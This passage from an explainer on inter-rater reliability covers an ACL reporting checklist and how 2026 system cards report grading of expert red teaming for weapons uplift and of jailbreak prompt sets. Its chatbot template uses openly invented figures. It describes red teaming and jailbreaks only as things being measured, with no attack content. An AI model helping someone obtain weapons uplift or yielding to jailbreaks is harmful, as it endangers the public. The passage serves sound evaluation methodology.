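Here "after" is 0 before 2022 and 1 from 2022 onwards. The coefficient *b* is the yearly improvement before the checklist, *c* is any sudden jump, and *d* is any change in the yearly improvement. Scores rose steadily until 2021, moved up modestly in 2022 and then improved more slowly than before. The researchers found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement from the checklist.

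This does not show that the checklist failed or caused the slowdown, because the study has no comparison group of similar conferences without a checklist. The start date is also unclear. The checklist was based on one that another major conference, NeurIPS, had used in 2021, and ACL conferences adopted it at different times while also changing how they reviewed papers. Authors may have begun to report more before 2022 because they expected the new rules.

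The forecast of what would have happened without the checklist is uncertain too. It extends a straight line from only four years of data, but reporting might have levelled off anyway, because no score can rise above 1 and the easiest improvements probably came first.

A change in the mix of tasks, which the researchers also tested as an explanation, can't fully account for the slowdown. Model evaluations became much more common after 2022, and their weaker reporting could have pulled down the average, but scores for dataset-building tasks levelled off at about the same time.

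### What do frontier model reports disclose?

Developers of the most capable models publish *system cards*, reports on a new model's abilities and risks. Experts grade some of the tests in these reports, particularly tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Two of Anthropic's cards from 2026 describe such tests in some detail. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and rate how useful it was. In the other tests, people complete a task with the model's help and graders score their work.

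| Test | Graders | Blinding | Agreement | How Anthropic handled disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April): expert red teaming | More than a dozen, with their fields | Not stated | The median and the number of high ratings | Used the median |
| Claude Mythos Preview: protocol-writing trial | Not described | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos Preview: scenario-writing trial | "Multiple external expert graders", working independently | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
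| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September): expert red teaming | A panel, with its fields | Not stated | A chart of individual ratings | Used the median for biology; not stated for chemistry |
| Claude Mythos 5.1: team planning exercise | Independent experts, the same for every team | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Anthropic gives no agreement coefficient for any of these tests. It does publish the rubric for red teaming, with an anchor for every score. On the scale for *uplift*, or how much the model helps, 0 means nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and 4 means rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's.

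For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also set out in advance how it would interpret the uplift ratings. A median of 2 or more would be a meaningful sign that the model could help people with basic training make known weapons. Ratings of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, would be a sign that it could help with novel ones. These thresholds limit the influence of one unusually strict or lenient expert. The median was 2, and nobody gave a 4.

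The rule for the scenario-writing trial is less clear. Ten biologists each spent up to 16 hours writing a plan with the model's help. Anthropic would have treated even one plan as notable if graders judged that it was credible and that the model had substantially helped. Anthropic does not state whether all the graders had to agree or only a majority, which could matter a great deal because one plan can decide the result.

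In the red teaming of Claude Mythos 5.1, two chemistry experts compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, which corresponds to a 3 on the uplift scale, while another gave it a 0. Anthropic reports this disagreement but does not explain it. Each expert rated a scenario they had developed with the model, so the 0 might reflect a harder scenario, less effective prompting or a stricter standard. An agreement coefficient would not be meaningful because the experts did not rate the same items. Asking a second expert to rate each saved conversation would help show whether their standards differed.

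In the team planning exercise, two teams with specialists in plant disease slightly outscored three teams of general biologists. Anthropic does not say how many graders there were or how closely they agreed, so readers can't tell whether the specialists' lead was larger than the noise in the grading. It reports that the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. This suggests that the graders did not know who had written each plan, but Anthropic does not say so directly.

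STREAM calls for developers to report the number of graders, whether they were blinded and how closely they agreed. Developers can publish all three without revealing the dangerous biological details they have good reason to withhold.

The first safety results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are rates, such as the share of responses that comply with OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for its fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick the model into giving harmful help. It does not describe the graders alongside these rates, so readers can't tell whether to look for agreement between human graders, validation of a model judge, or both. OpenAI does warn that scores from older cards may not be comparable because its graders change over time.

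### A reporting template

A full report of inter-rater reliability can fit into two short tables. In this example, which uses invented figures, the health service has evaluated 600 of its chatbot's answers. The poor version is a single sentence, "Raters agreed 90% of the time."

| Item | Poor version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Raters and qualifications | Missing | Two trained raters with no medical background scored citations and clarity. A general practitioner and a hospital pharmacist scored clinical safety. |
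| Training | Missing | The trained raters discussed 30 practice answers, then passed a 20-answer test. The clinicians discussed 20 practice answers. The service discarded all practice scores. |
| Blinding | Missing | Raters did not know which version of the chatbot wrote each answer and could not see one another's scores. |
| Items per rater | Missing | 400 answers for each trained rater and 600 for each clinician |
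| Overlap | Missing | Both trained raters scored the same random 200 answers and divided the other 400. Both clinicians scored all 600. |
| Agreement | 90%, pooled | A separate coefficient and interval for each dimension, from the ratings before adjudication |
| Adjudication | Missing | A third trained rater decided 20 disputed citation verdicts and rescored 4 answers whose clarity scores were two points apart. The service averaged the other clarity scores. A senior pharmacist checked 24 disputed safety verdicts against a drug reference and found 15 of those answers unsafe. |

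The second table gives the agreement for each dimension, also with invented figures:

| Dimension | Coefficient and variant | Value (95% interval) | Percent agreement before adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations support the answer (yes or no) | Cohen's kappa | 0.69 (0.56–0.81) | 90% |
| Clarity (1 to 5) | Weighted kappa, linear weights | 0.72 (0.65–0.78) | 70% exact; 98% within one point |
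| Clinical safety (safe or unsafe) | Cohen's kappa | 0.65 (0.51–0.78) | 96% overall; 67% on "unsafe" |

Format compliance and working links are missing from the second table because a program checks them.

The 90% in the poor version is correct. Pairs of raters judged the same answers 1,000 times and agreed 896 times (576 for safety, 180 for citations and 140 for clarity). But this pooled figure depends heavily on how many answers the service double-rated on each dimension. Leaving out clarity would raise it to nearly 95% without any rater becoming more consistent.

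The pooled figure also hides the disagreement that matters most to patients. At least one clinician called 48 answers unsafe, but both clinicians did so for only 24. The service can show this by publishing the four counts behind the safety figures: both clinicians called 552 answers safe and 24 unsafe, the general practitioner alone called 14 unsafe, and the pharmacist alone called 10 unsafe. Readers can then use these counts to calculate a different coefficient.
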